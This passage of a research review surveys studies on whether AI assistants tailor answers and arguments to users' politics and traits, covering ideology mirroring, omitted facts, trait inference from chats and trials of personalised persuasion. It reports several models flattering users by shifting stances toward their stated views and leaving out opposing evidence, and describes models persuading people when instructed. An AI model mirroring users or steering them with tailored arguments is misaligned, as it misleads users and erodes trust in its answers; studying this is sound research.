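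In the user-history part of the test, a short biography comes before a question from a national election survey. One biography describes a Black man in his forties with a secondary education who calls himself liberal, and is followed by a question about whether the US should give Israel military aid. A second version changes only "liberal" to "conservative". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 such profiles so they could separate the effect of ideology from those of the other traits. The prompts contained no instruction to adapt.

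All eight models in this part of the study shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology, whether liberal or conservative. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open models. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. This agrees with Hagar's TRACE experiment, in which a stated party affected the sources that agents cited but a job associated with a party did not.

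The biography results are evidence only of mirroring, because the models had to pick one of five options and could not give reasons. Part of the gap may not even be mirroring, since a model could take a first-person biography followed by a survey question as a request to predict that person's answer. Refusals are a smaller problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of these prompts at the first attempt, but the effect of ideology remained when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only questions that a model had answered for users of every ideology.

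They did collect open answers of up to 50 words when they varied the question instead of the user. The average difference between opposing versions, again on the five-point scale, varied by model, and the table gives the range.

| What differed | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated ideology | 0.61 to 1.48 | Not tested |
| Politically loaded terms | 0.16 to 1.55 | 0.25 to 0.92 |
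| A premise built into the question | 0.34 to 1.26 | 0.70 to 2.21 |

For the loaded terms, one version of a question referred to the Ukrainian government and Russia's unprovoked invasion, and the other to the Kiev regime and Russia's special military operation. Swapping such terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. If Maya and Frank use the vocabulary of their own political camps, they may get different answers even from an assistant with no memory.

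Premises in the user's question produced the biggest shifts in open answers, but these shifts are weak evidence of tailoring. In one pair of questions, the user asked either how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits or how immigration depresses wages. A model that just answers the question will give different reasons to each, because the user has already chosen the line of argument.

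### Users who reveal their politics in conversation

People rarely start by giving an assistant a list of demographic facts about themselves, so Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users reveal their views over seven messages. In the abortion script, the user says hello, mentions the coming election, gives an opinion in three messages, sums it up and thanks the assistant. Only the opinions differ between users, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

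The user then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and twice presses for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they want. Afterwards the user asks the assistant to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal. This checks whether the assistant noticed the user's politics, since an assistant that hadn't would also give everyone the same answer. On the three topics with five levels of opinion, every system's placements followed the identity in the script.

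Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems on five topics. An answer counted as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. Two LLM judges scored the other answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. A human coder scored a sample of the answers and was within one point of the judges 78% of the time.

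| System | Refusals on abortion | Average stance across the five kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, from few answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No answers to score |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of mirroring. Its answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives proposed a compromise. The other systems answered only a minority of the questions, and their averages are based on those answers. When Timoneda scored every refusal at whichever extreme would most weaken the pattern, only GPT-5.5 still showed mirroring on abortion.

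Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own view in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. How often it gave a view varied more between users than what it said.

The systems did not treat every topic this way. All six moved towards the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of mirroring. All six condemned Nazism even when the user had defended it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers almost identical answers, in line with the scientific consensus. Grok was the exception, averaging 6.78 out of 10 for the strongest sceptics, against 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing. But it averaged only 8.35 for the strongest believers, so some of the drop must come from having the earlier conversation at all and not from the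 user's opinion.

After the abortion questions, the user asked about a new subject, whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's position on abortion. The other systems had correctly placed users on a general political scale, but this made no visible difference to their stance on guns.

Results like these can become outdated quickly. Timoneda had tested Grok 3 with the same script in February 2026, and when it answered on abortion, it mirrored both liberals and conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 was mirroring only conservatives. Counting refusals as neutral would hide this change, because the two versions then have similar averages (5.10 and 4.72).

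The mirroring in these conversations was unrequested. But the scores cover only stance and refusal, so they could easily miss arguments matched to a user's values. For example, a refusal that sets out both sides might begin with the unborn child for one user and with a woman's control of her own body for another. Replies to the seven opening messages suggest that refusals can hide a lean towards the user. DeepSeek and Mistral refused most direct questions about abortion, but their last replies before the question had already leaned towards the user. For DeepSeek, those replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

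Claude's last replies to strong conservatives also leaned towards their views, at 2.97, but every one pushed back by arguing for exceptions in cases such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Timoneda did not compare the reasons in these replies with those Claude gave other users, so the result only hints at where value-matched argument might occur.

### Facts that an answer leaves out

Choosing an argument is more like leaving out one side's evidence than like taking a position. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) checked for such omissions in open answers from 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked for a commentary of up to 200 words. The prompts included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three LLM judges scored each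 commentary's stance and marked faults by majority vote.

| Information about the user | Omits one side's facts or arguments | Treats one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 18% |
| Political group | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion on the news item | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

Adding a description of the user's political group doubled the share of commentaries that left out one side's case. This is good evidence that information about a user affects which facts the model gives them. It is still evidence of mirroring, though, because the commentaries' stance also moved towards the user's group. A model that argues for Frank's side of the carbon tax debate will naturally leave out some of the evidence for Maya's.

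The omissions weren't entirely unprompted either. Fu and colleagues never asked for tailored content, but their system prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below" and forbade it to mention the user's name, persona or social category. Those lines could have led the model to adapt its answer without showing it. The experiment therefore falls between only giving a model remembered facts about a user and giving it a general instruction to personalise.

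Models that responded strongly to a group label tended to respond weakly to a stated opinion, with a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models. Kimi K2.5 even moved away from stated opinions. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right by almost 7 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The judges agreed less with one another when prompts contained both a group label and an opinion, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if the pattern holds, some models fit their answers to a stereotype of the user's group more than to what the user said. If Frank is a navy veteran who cares mainly about poverty, such an assistant would still send him the argument about hostile states.

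A benchmark that used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi K2.5 as resistant to sycophancy. Fu and colleagues recommend testing both stated opinions and background. This also matters for assistants with memory, because a stored profile may contain a user's background but not their view on the question.

### Users in distress

Political views are a small part of what people tell an assistant. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability expressed, such as distress or a request for help. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation and agreement with a belief. They estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply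 to each type of message.

When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. Some of the difference may come from how the conversations were collected, because the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study, while users of the two companion apps chose which chats to donate.

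The GPT-4.1 data are more relevant to memory, because 110 people talked to the model once a week for four weeks and it remembered earlier sessions. The probability that it would respond to inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and it increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere instead. The mix of user messages barely changed, so a shift in what people brought up doesn't explain the trend. Memory might, but the study had no group without memory, and people may also disclose things differently to a chatbot they have used for a month.

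Chu and colleagues also compared groups of users, but they call these results exploratory because some groups were very small. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of people who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness, with a gap of 27 points when they described distress caused by outside events. Replika asked such people more questions about inner distress, a gap of 26 points. When users with a strong bond to the chatbot sought help, GPT-4.1 gave them more warmth and less advice.

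Only five differences between groups remained significant after the strictest statistical correction. All five were between groups defined by what people talked about, such as emotional support or casual chat, rather than by their mental health or attachment to the chatbot. The audit is therefore weak evidence that these systems treat vulnerable people differently because of who they are.

The audit also doesn't measure mirroring or value-matched argument, apart from the category for agreeing with a belief. If Maya were anxious about the climate, the audit would record whether a chatbot replied with a question, comfort or a suggestion, but not whether the suggestion appealed to fairness. The GPT-4.1 study used a minimal system prompt meant to bring out default behaviour. The instructions behind the Character.AI and Replika conversations are unknown, so operators or users may have asked for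 adaptation.

### The same advice with different reasons

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), a small study of ChatGPT, comes closest to directly testing value-matched argument. The researchers gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programmes, and never named a party. Some accounts had the opinions in ChatGPT's memory, and others had them in the settings box for anything else ChatGPT should know about the user. The researchers then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects, without asking ChatGPT to adapt its answers.

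Several answers gave the same advice for different reasons. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education to both users with stored memories. It presented this to the Republican as a way to unite a divided country by teaching its history and values, and to the Democrat as a way to support a working democracy, a competitive economy and social mobility. A user with no stored opinions got much the same reasons as the Democrat.

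The answers on whether voter registration should be necessary matched the carbon tax example even more closely. ChatGPT said yes to both users who had filled in the settings box, but it stressed checking voters' identity and eligibility when answering the Republican, and including more people when answering the Democrat. With stored memories, the answers were more alike. All of them mentioned preventing fraud, though only the Republican's left out problems with the current system.

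These examples are suggestive, but the evidence is thin because the researchers collected one answer per user for most questions, and ChatGPT's answers vary a lot by chance. By the researchers' own measure of overlap, the two sets of answers for the Republican, one from memory and one from the settings box, shared on average 23% of their distinct words. The memory-based answers for the Republican and the Democrat shared 24%. By this crude measure, changing the user's politics made no more difference than changing where ChatGPT stored the same opinions.

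The stored memories also contained more than the four opinions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had to discuss abortion at length to get ChatGPT to save the Democrat's view on it, and the saved note included a call for more education about reproductive rights. That may be partly why education came first in the Democrat's list. They also didn't hold the conclusions fixed. On the same question about America, ChatGPT told the Republican with the settings box to secure the border and the Democrat to invest in clean energy, which is ordinary mirroring. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

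Even if we accept this result, the matching reasons may not have been attempts to persuade. Neither user had any reason to oppose better schools, so ChatGPT wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. It may have repeated themes from its input, as it would bring up cooking with a user who often talks about food. Stronger evidence of persuasion would be an argument that uses a person's values against their stated view, as when the assistant gives Frank a patriotic argument for a tax he opposes.

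No published study appears to have directly tested whether assistants match their arguments to a user's values without being asked. Such a test would give a model a user's history without telling it to adapt, keep the model's conclusion the same for every user, and repeat each question often enough to rule out chance. This behavior is plausible but not established. Models infer a user's politics from ordinary conversation, change which facts they include when they know the user's group, and can fit arguments to values on request. But five of the six systems did not use a user's views on abortion when the subject changed to guns.

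Evidence that assistants mirror users' views can't show whether they also tailor their arguments. An assistant needs to win Frank over only if it holds to its conclusion instead of siding with him against the tax, so value-matched arguments may be most common in systems that do well on tests of sycophancy.

Timoneda's conversations about climate change may contain a partial answer. Four systems that weren't told to adapt gave sceptics and believers nearly the same conclusion, in 50 conversations for each kind of user. Timoneda plans to publish every transcript, so other researchers could code the reasons the systems gave to each kind of user. They would have to allow for what the users had said. The strongest sceptic complains that scientists are after grant money, and a good answer might address that complaint whatever the user's values.

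## Can models work out what will convince a particular person?

An assistant can appeal to Frank's values only if it can tell what they are and which argument for the carbon tax suits them. Researchers usually test this by instructing a model to persuade someone, so their results show what models can do on request. To tailor an argument, a model must infer from a person's writing what they are like, predict which argument will move them, and make that argument well. Models now write good arguments and can guess some traits, but they are much worse at predicting which argument will persuade a particular person.

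### Inferring traits from chats

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users directly stated things such as their age, gender or family role, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both false guesses and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the clues to country and gender.

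The score for country is probably the least impressive, since anyone writing in Portuguese is likely to be the Brazilian. The errors are more informative. The model took half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, for instance that technical questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. An assistant that acted on such guesses would often tailor its arguments to traits the user doesn't have.

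Age and gender also reveal little about why Frank might oppose a tax. Personality might reveal more, but it is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports that three models, given interview transcripts, produced personality scores that were consistent with one another but poorly matched scores from validated questionnaires.

### Predicting which argument will work

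Even an accurate list of someone's beliefs and wishes may not determine which argument will persuade them. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the person who got wet, but the person who did all the work needs someone else to do the chores. Frank might likewise oppose the carbon tax because he drives a long way to work, or because he doesn't trust the government to pay the money back.

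An early attempt to measure this skill used votes from a debating website, where users recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading a debate. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 received a debate and a voter's demographic details, and predicted whether the voter would end up for, against or undecided. On debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, it was right 44.4% of the time, while paid human workers were right 39.9% of the time and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

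Rescala and colleagues proposed such tests as a cheap substitute for measuring how well each new model can target political messages at real people. But a voter who supported the death penalty before a debate will probably support it afterwards, whatever the debaters said. Without seeing the arguments, GPT-4 was also right 42.8% of the time about voters' views before the debate, so nearly all of its accuracy could come from guessing people's politics.

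Researchers have since replaced demographic details with what people have written. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied ChangeMyView, the forum that Chen and colleagues used to test LLM judges. Their system searches a poster's earlier Reddit activity, on average 784 posts and comments, for anything likely to matter in the current disagreement. It condenses the results into a short profile, which a language model uses to predict whether a particular reply will change the poster's mind. The researchers trained both the search and the summary to make these predictions more accurate.

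| Predicting model | F1 without history | F1 with history | AUC without history | AUC with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a reply that changed the poster's mind above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is a better guide than F1 here because F1 also depends on how readily a model predicts success. The larger Llama model's F1 rose by about 40%, but its AUC rose by only 0.03. User history helped the two Llama models a little, but none of the three models became good at predicting which replies would change the poster's mind.

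Performance depended heavily on which parts of a user's history the profile included. When the profile contained only demographic details, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell below 0.08, far worse than with no profile. Park and colleagues also found that the least useful records for each post were more likely than the most useful ones to share its topic. Commercial memory systems often retrieve notes by their similarity to the question, so they may miss some of the facts that would help most with persuasion.

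However, the three models disagreed about which records were useful. On average, two models shared only about 1.3 of their top five records, and their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. A record that revealed something important about the poster should have helped all three models, so the usefulness scores may partly reflect noise or the quirks of each model.

### Persuading a simulated client

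*Ψ-Bench* tests inference, prediction and writing together, in conversations with simulated clients. Of its 690 cases, 500 begin with a ChangeMyView post and 90 with a question to a therapist. The other 100 begin with an everyday request written by GPT-4o, such as one for a lift to the airport. The tested model has three turns to change the client's opinion, improve their outlook or get them to help.

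DeepSeek-v3.2 plays every client, following a profile that includes occupation, personality and manner of speaking. The tested model doesn't see the profile. The researchers reconstructed the profiles for the debates from statistics about the real posters' interests and writing style, and adapted invented personas for the other conversations. They also told the clients to be stubborn, because language models otherwise give in too easily.

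DeepSeek-v3.2 also scores each conversation from 1 to 9 for general quality, for how well the model adapted to the client, and for its effect on the client. Most of the ten tested models scored above 7 for quality, but the best, GPT-5.1, averaged only 5.79 for effect, less than 67% of the maximum. That percentage isn't a success rate. In a debate, a 5 means the client has moved towards the model's view but keeps some reservations. In a counselling session, even a 1 means the client finds the advice reasonable and intends to try it.

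Giving the models the client's profile raised their effect scores by 18% on average. To check whether the profile's content caused the increase, the researchers also gave two models the profile in their collection least similar to the client's. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the persuader, the average effect was 4.47 without a profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one. In debates alone, the wrong profile produced about a third of the gain, perhaps because every profile came with an instruction to use it.

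This is good evidence that models can use a profile when told to, but the test is easier than persuading a real person like Frank, because the client acts out the same text that the persuader has read.

The models also did better with profiles inferred from the conversation. DeepSeek's effect score rose to 4.85 with profiles it had inferred itself, and to 5.05 with profiles from a small model trained to infer them. Yet the inferred profiles weren't very accurate. In debates, DeepSeek's scored 48.6 out of 100 for similarity to the true profile, while the deliberately wrong ones scored 47.3. A few relevant details may be enough, or the models may argue better when they have a description of a particular person to address.

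Simulated clients may be adequate for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to which argument will persuade a particular person. In a small check, five people described themselves and argued with a model in 50 conversations. Simulated clients with the same descriptions then argued about the same topics. The average effect was similar (4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations), but the correlation between paired conversations was only about 0.45.

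Scores also depend heavily on how the researchers build the client. Zhuang and colleagues gave their clients detailed life histories that explain their opinions, and counted a success only if the client accepted the claim explicitly and without conditions. One persuader, using the same strategy throughout, succeeded with 37% of these clients, compared with 89% to 100% on three other benchmarks. Its success rate on their benchmark was 49% when GPT-5 nano played the client and judged the outcome, and 10% when a Qwen model did both.

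### Persuading people without understanding them

A model may also persuade people without working out what they think. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in others it had to find out.

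In some experiments the target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned preferences. A persuader who revealed everything to it would lose, because the program would then choose a different proposal. In other experiments the target was a person, who either played a role with assigned preferences or acted on their own preferences. The table shows the win rates of human persuaders and of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

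| Target | o3, preferences hidden | o3, preferences shown | Humans, preferences hidden | Humans, preferences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 made good use of preferences it could see but failed to discover hidden ones. Against people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, even though it asked them very little. When people had their own preferences and o3 couldn't see them, it asked about their knowledge or wishes only 0.6 times per game and relied mostly on giving them many facts. The 94% comes from 18 games, and its difference from the 43% was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games.

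So o3 could influence people despite its poor score against the program, but its success with them wasn't evidence that it had tailored anything. The results also suggest that memory could matter, because an assistant with stored notes about Frank has some of the information that o3 failed to seek out. Its situation is closer to the games in which o3 could see the target's preferences.

### Remembering what worked last time

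A long history can also record how someone responded to earlier attempts at persuasion. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 customers renewing their car insurance between 2015 and 2025, with occasional events such as an accident or a job loss. Its system keeps notes on each customer's past conversations, apparent trust, bargaining and response to different kinds of appeal. It also stores explanations of why particular replies were persuasive.

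Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how persuasive new replies were on a scale of 1 to 5. With a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the average rose from 3.25 without memory to 4.10 with the full system. With the stronger GLM-5.1, it rose from 3.52 to 4.74, but an existing method that only keeps a running summary of past conversations scored 4.68. A strong model may therefore need little more than a decent record of earlier conversations, which is close to what ordinary memory features provide.

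Kirti and colleagues also removed each part of the system, one at a time. The small model's rating fell to between 2.2 and 2.6, and they concluded that every part was essential. But those ratings are lower than the 3.25 the model received with no memory, so the removals may have disrupted the system in some other way.

No real customers took part. The stored explanations came from GPT-5, which picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies, so "what worked" partly means what another model predicted would work. Human raters rated the system's replies better at advancing the sale than those of a rival memory system in 44 of 75 comparisons, with 11 ties, but they were judging text, not deciding whether to buy insurance.

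### Ability and propensity

These experiments measure ability (what a model can do when given the task) rather than propensity (what it tends to do unasked). GPT-5.1's score on *Ψ-Bench* is evidence that it can adapt an argument to a client when told to persuade, but not that it would do so if Frank just asked about the carbon tax.

A model's ability limits how well it can tailor an argument to Frank unasked, but a benchmark score can understate that ability. DeepSeek's score rose when it received a profile from a small trained model, although DeepSeek hadn't changed, and a better prompt might raise the score further.

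A low score doesn't rule out unrequested tailoring either. The simulated client may be too stubborn to persuade, or unmoved by appeals that work on people. A model can also tailor its arguments badly, for example by giving a woman reasons it chose for a man.

Researchers could measure propensity by giving the same models the same profiles as memory, without the instruction to persuade. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much more a model can tailor persuasion than it does unasked.

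## Does a tailored argument move people more than a general one?

How much unrequested tailoring matters depends partly on whether tailored arguments work. If the patriotic case for a carbon tax moves Frank no further than a general one would, choosing it for him without telling him may still be objectionable, but the choice hasn't affected what he believes. Several trials have compared tailored and general arguments on real people, and their results range from an apparently large benefit to none. In nearly all of them, the researchers told the model to tailor its arguments, so the trials test whether tailoring works but don't show what models do unasked.

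### Early results in both directions

One of the first positive results came from marketing. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. For their last experiment, they invited back 297 people who had already taken a personality test and had ChatGPT write each of them advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. Overall, people found messages that fitted their profiles more persuasive than general ones, and the fitted messages also had more influence on measures such as how much people would pay.

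The profiles came from questionnaires, but an assistant would usually have to infer someone's personality from chats, which models do poorly. Finding an advertisement persuasive is also very different from changing an opinion.

A political experiment published in the same year found that GPT-4's messages were equally persuasive whether or not it had adapted them to readers' demographics. Teeny and Matz warned in a letter against concluding that AI can't make personalised persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts, who had run the experiment, agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and thought later work might well find an effect. The two teams therefore disagreed less than their results suggested, since Teeny and Matz had studied personality and mostly consumer choices, while Hackenburg and Margetts had studied demographics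 and politics.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that a debating model shifted opinions 51% of the time, compared with 32% for static texts by human writers. However, the study had only 33 participants, and this version of the model used invented statistics as well as personal information.

### What the 81.2% figure compares

Tailoring seemed to help much more when GPT-4 debated people live. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the US for ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4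 to use these facts "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

| Opponent | Knew the six facts | Odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Baseline |
| Human | Yes | 15.7% lower, not significant |
| GPT-4 | No | 21.9% higher, not significant |
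| GPT-4 | Yes | 81.2% higher |

Salvi and colleagues also express the last result as a percentage of wins. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. If we compare debates against the informed GPT-4 with debates against an uninformed human, one pair at a time, and leave out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of pairs.

Both figures compare GPT-4 with the facts to a human without them, so they can't show how much the facts contributed. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported this difference as significant, but the researchers corrected a calculation error in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If the facts made no difference, chance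 would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

Converted in the same way as before, the corrected result implies that the informed GPT-4 would win about 60% of comparisons with the uninformed one, with an interval from 49% to 69%. With only 150 debates in each group, the data are compatible with both no benefit and a very large one. The best guess is still a sizeable benefit, so the corrected result isn't evidence against personalisation. But the 81.2% figure comes from a different comparison and doesn't measure the effect of personal data.

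In the transcripts, GPT-4's style barely changed when it had the facts, as measured by software that counts types of words. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues instead, which might have made it more persuasive. This would be the kind of tailoring in Ruth's and Daniel's answers, where the reasons differ but the tone may not, and counting word types would easily miss it.

The debates also differed from a conversation with an assistant because participants spent ten minutes arguing for one side, which someone asking an assistant whether to take a statin hasn't just done. In every group except the one that faced the informed GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have been that it stopped people from persuading themselves.

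*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) adds almost no evidence about tailoring. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalised messages, and it came from the GPT-4 debates.

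### The largest trial

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. That is enough participants to measure a small effect. The researchers told the models which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

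The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, together with those ratings and explanations and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on the same information to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that reply.

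Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made conversations about 5% more effective. The 11 estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94, and four were clearly above zero. The two largest came from open models that used a second model to select each reply. Fine-tuning on personal information without that selection step added 0.02 points.

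Other changes to the models mattered far more.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model selecting each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| An instruction to use moral reframing | −0.78 |

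The table compares each of its two instructions with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The last row is directly relevant to Maya and Frank, because moral reframing is another name for value-matched argument. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people less than models given the plain instruction.

This may be because appeals to values took the place of facts. In the third experiment, models made about two checkable claims per conversation when told to use moral reframing, four with the plain instruction and 22 when told to concentrate on evidence. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. However, when the newer GPT-4o concentrated on evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

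Value-matched arguments may still work. Many of the models that had to reframe an argument had no information about the participant, so they had to guess which values to appeal to or find out during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that such techniques may suit human persuaders better than AI.

An assistant that draws on its user history may not gain the same 0.43 points, for two reasons. First, the general conversations were partly tailored, because a person who discusses a carbon tax for seven turns will usually explain what they dislike about it, and any model can respond to that. The trial therefore measured the benefit of knowing the person's view in advance, which is probably smaller than the benefit of knowing it at all. Second, the models knew nothing about participants' families, fears or past decisions. An assistant that remembers Ruth's father has that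 kind of information, but nobody has run a trial of comparable size with real chat histories.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from sample size. One of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons involved about 25,600 conversations and had a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of 0.20 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so a comparison with 300 people on the same scale would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take more than 40,000 conversations.

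These figures are rough, and other trials used different scales and topics. But the figures explain how several small trials of the same weak effect could report contradictory results. Most would find no significant effect. A few would find a significant benefit by luck, and their estimates would be too large, because a weak effect can reach significance in a small sample only if it is overestimated.

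Sample size can't explain why the effect in the largest trial is so small. Hackenburg and colleagues connect it to how people differ. Tailoring helps only if the argument that works best on one person isn't the one that works best on another. Write m(a, u) for the number of points by which argument a moves user u. The most that tailoring can add is

G = average over users of [the largest m(a, u) for that user] − [the largest average m(a, u) for any single argument]

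An invented example with two users and two arguments shows what this depends on.

| Argument for the carbon tax | Moves Maya | Moves Frank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 9 points | 8 points | 8.5 points |
| Less oil from hostile states | 7 points | 8.5 points | 7.75 points |

The fairness argument is the best single argument to give everyone, and it moves Maya and Frank 8.5 points on average. Giving each of them the argument that works better on them moves Maya 9 points and Frank 8.5, an average of 8.75. Perfect tailoring therefore adds only 0.25 points, even though Maya and Frank have very different values, because an argument that works well on one also works well on the other. If each argument instead moved its intended user 12 points and the other user 4, giving both users the same argument would move them 8 points on average, and perfect tailoring would move them 12.

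Tailoring also has to be accurate. In the table's example, an assistant that swapped the two arguments would move people 7.5 points on average. If it picked the wrong argument for one user in five, it would do no better than giving everybody the fairness argument, and with more mistakes it would do worse. When people respond in similar ways, tailoring helps only slightly, and only if the model understands each person very well.

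Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. That is plausible, but their trial measured the gain that models achieved, and G is the gain that a perfect judge of people would achieve. In Park and colleagues' tests on ChangeMyView, models were poor at predicting which reply would change a poster's mind, even with years of the poster's writing. The gain in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial could be small because people respond alike, or because models can't yet tell which argument suits whom. If the second explanation is right, the effect of tailoring could grow as models improve.

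### When the picture of the user is wrong

Unlike other trials, the donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues included some mistargeted appeals, which suited someone with the opposite traits to the reader's. For example, a religious, right-leaning man in his sixties would see an appeal suited to a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals got low ratings in both experiments. In the first, 658 participants rated them about a third of a standard deviation below its general ones. People also clicked "like" less often, or "dislike" more often, on GPT-4.5's mismatched appeals than on its general ones.

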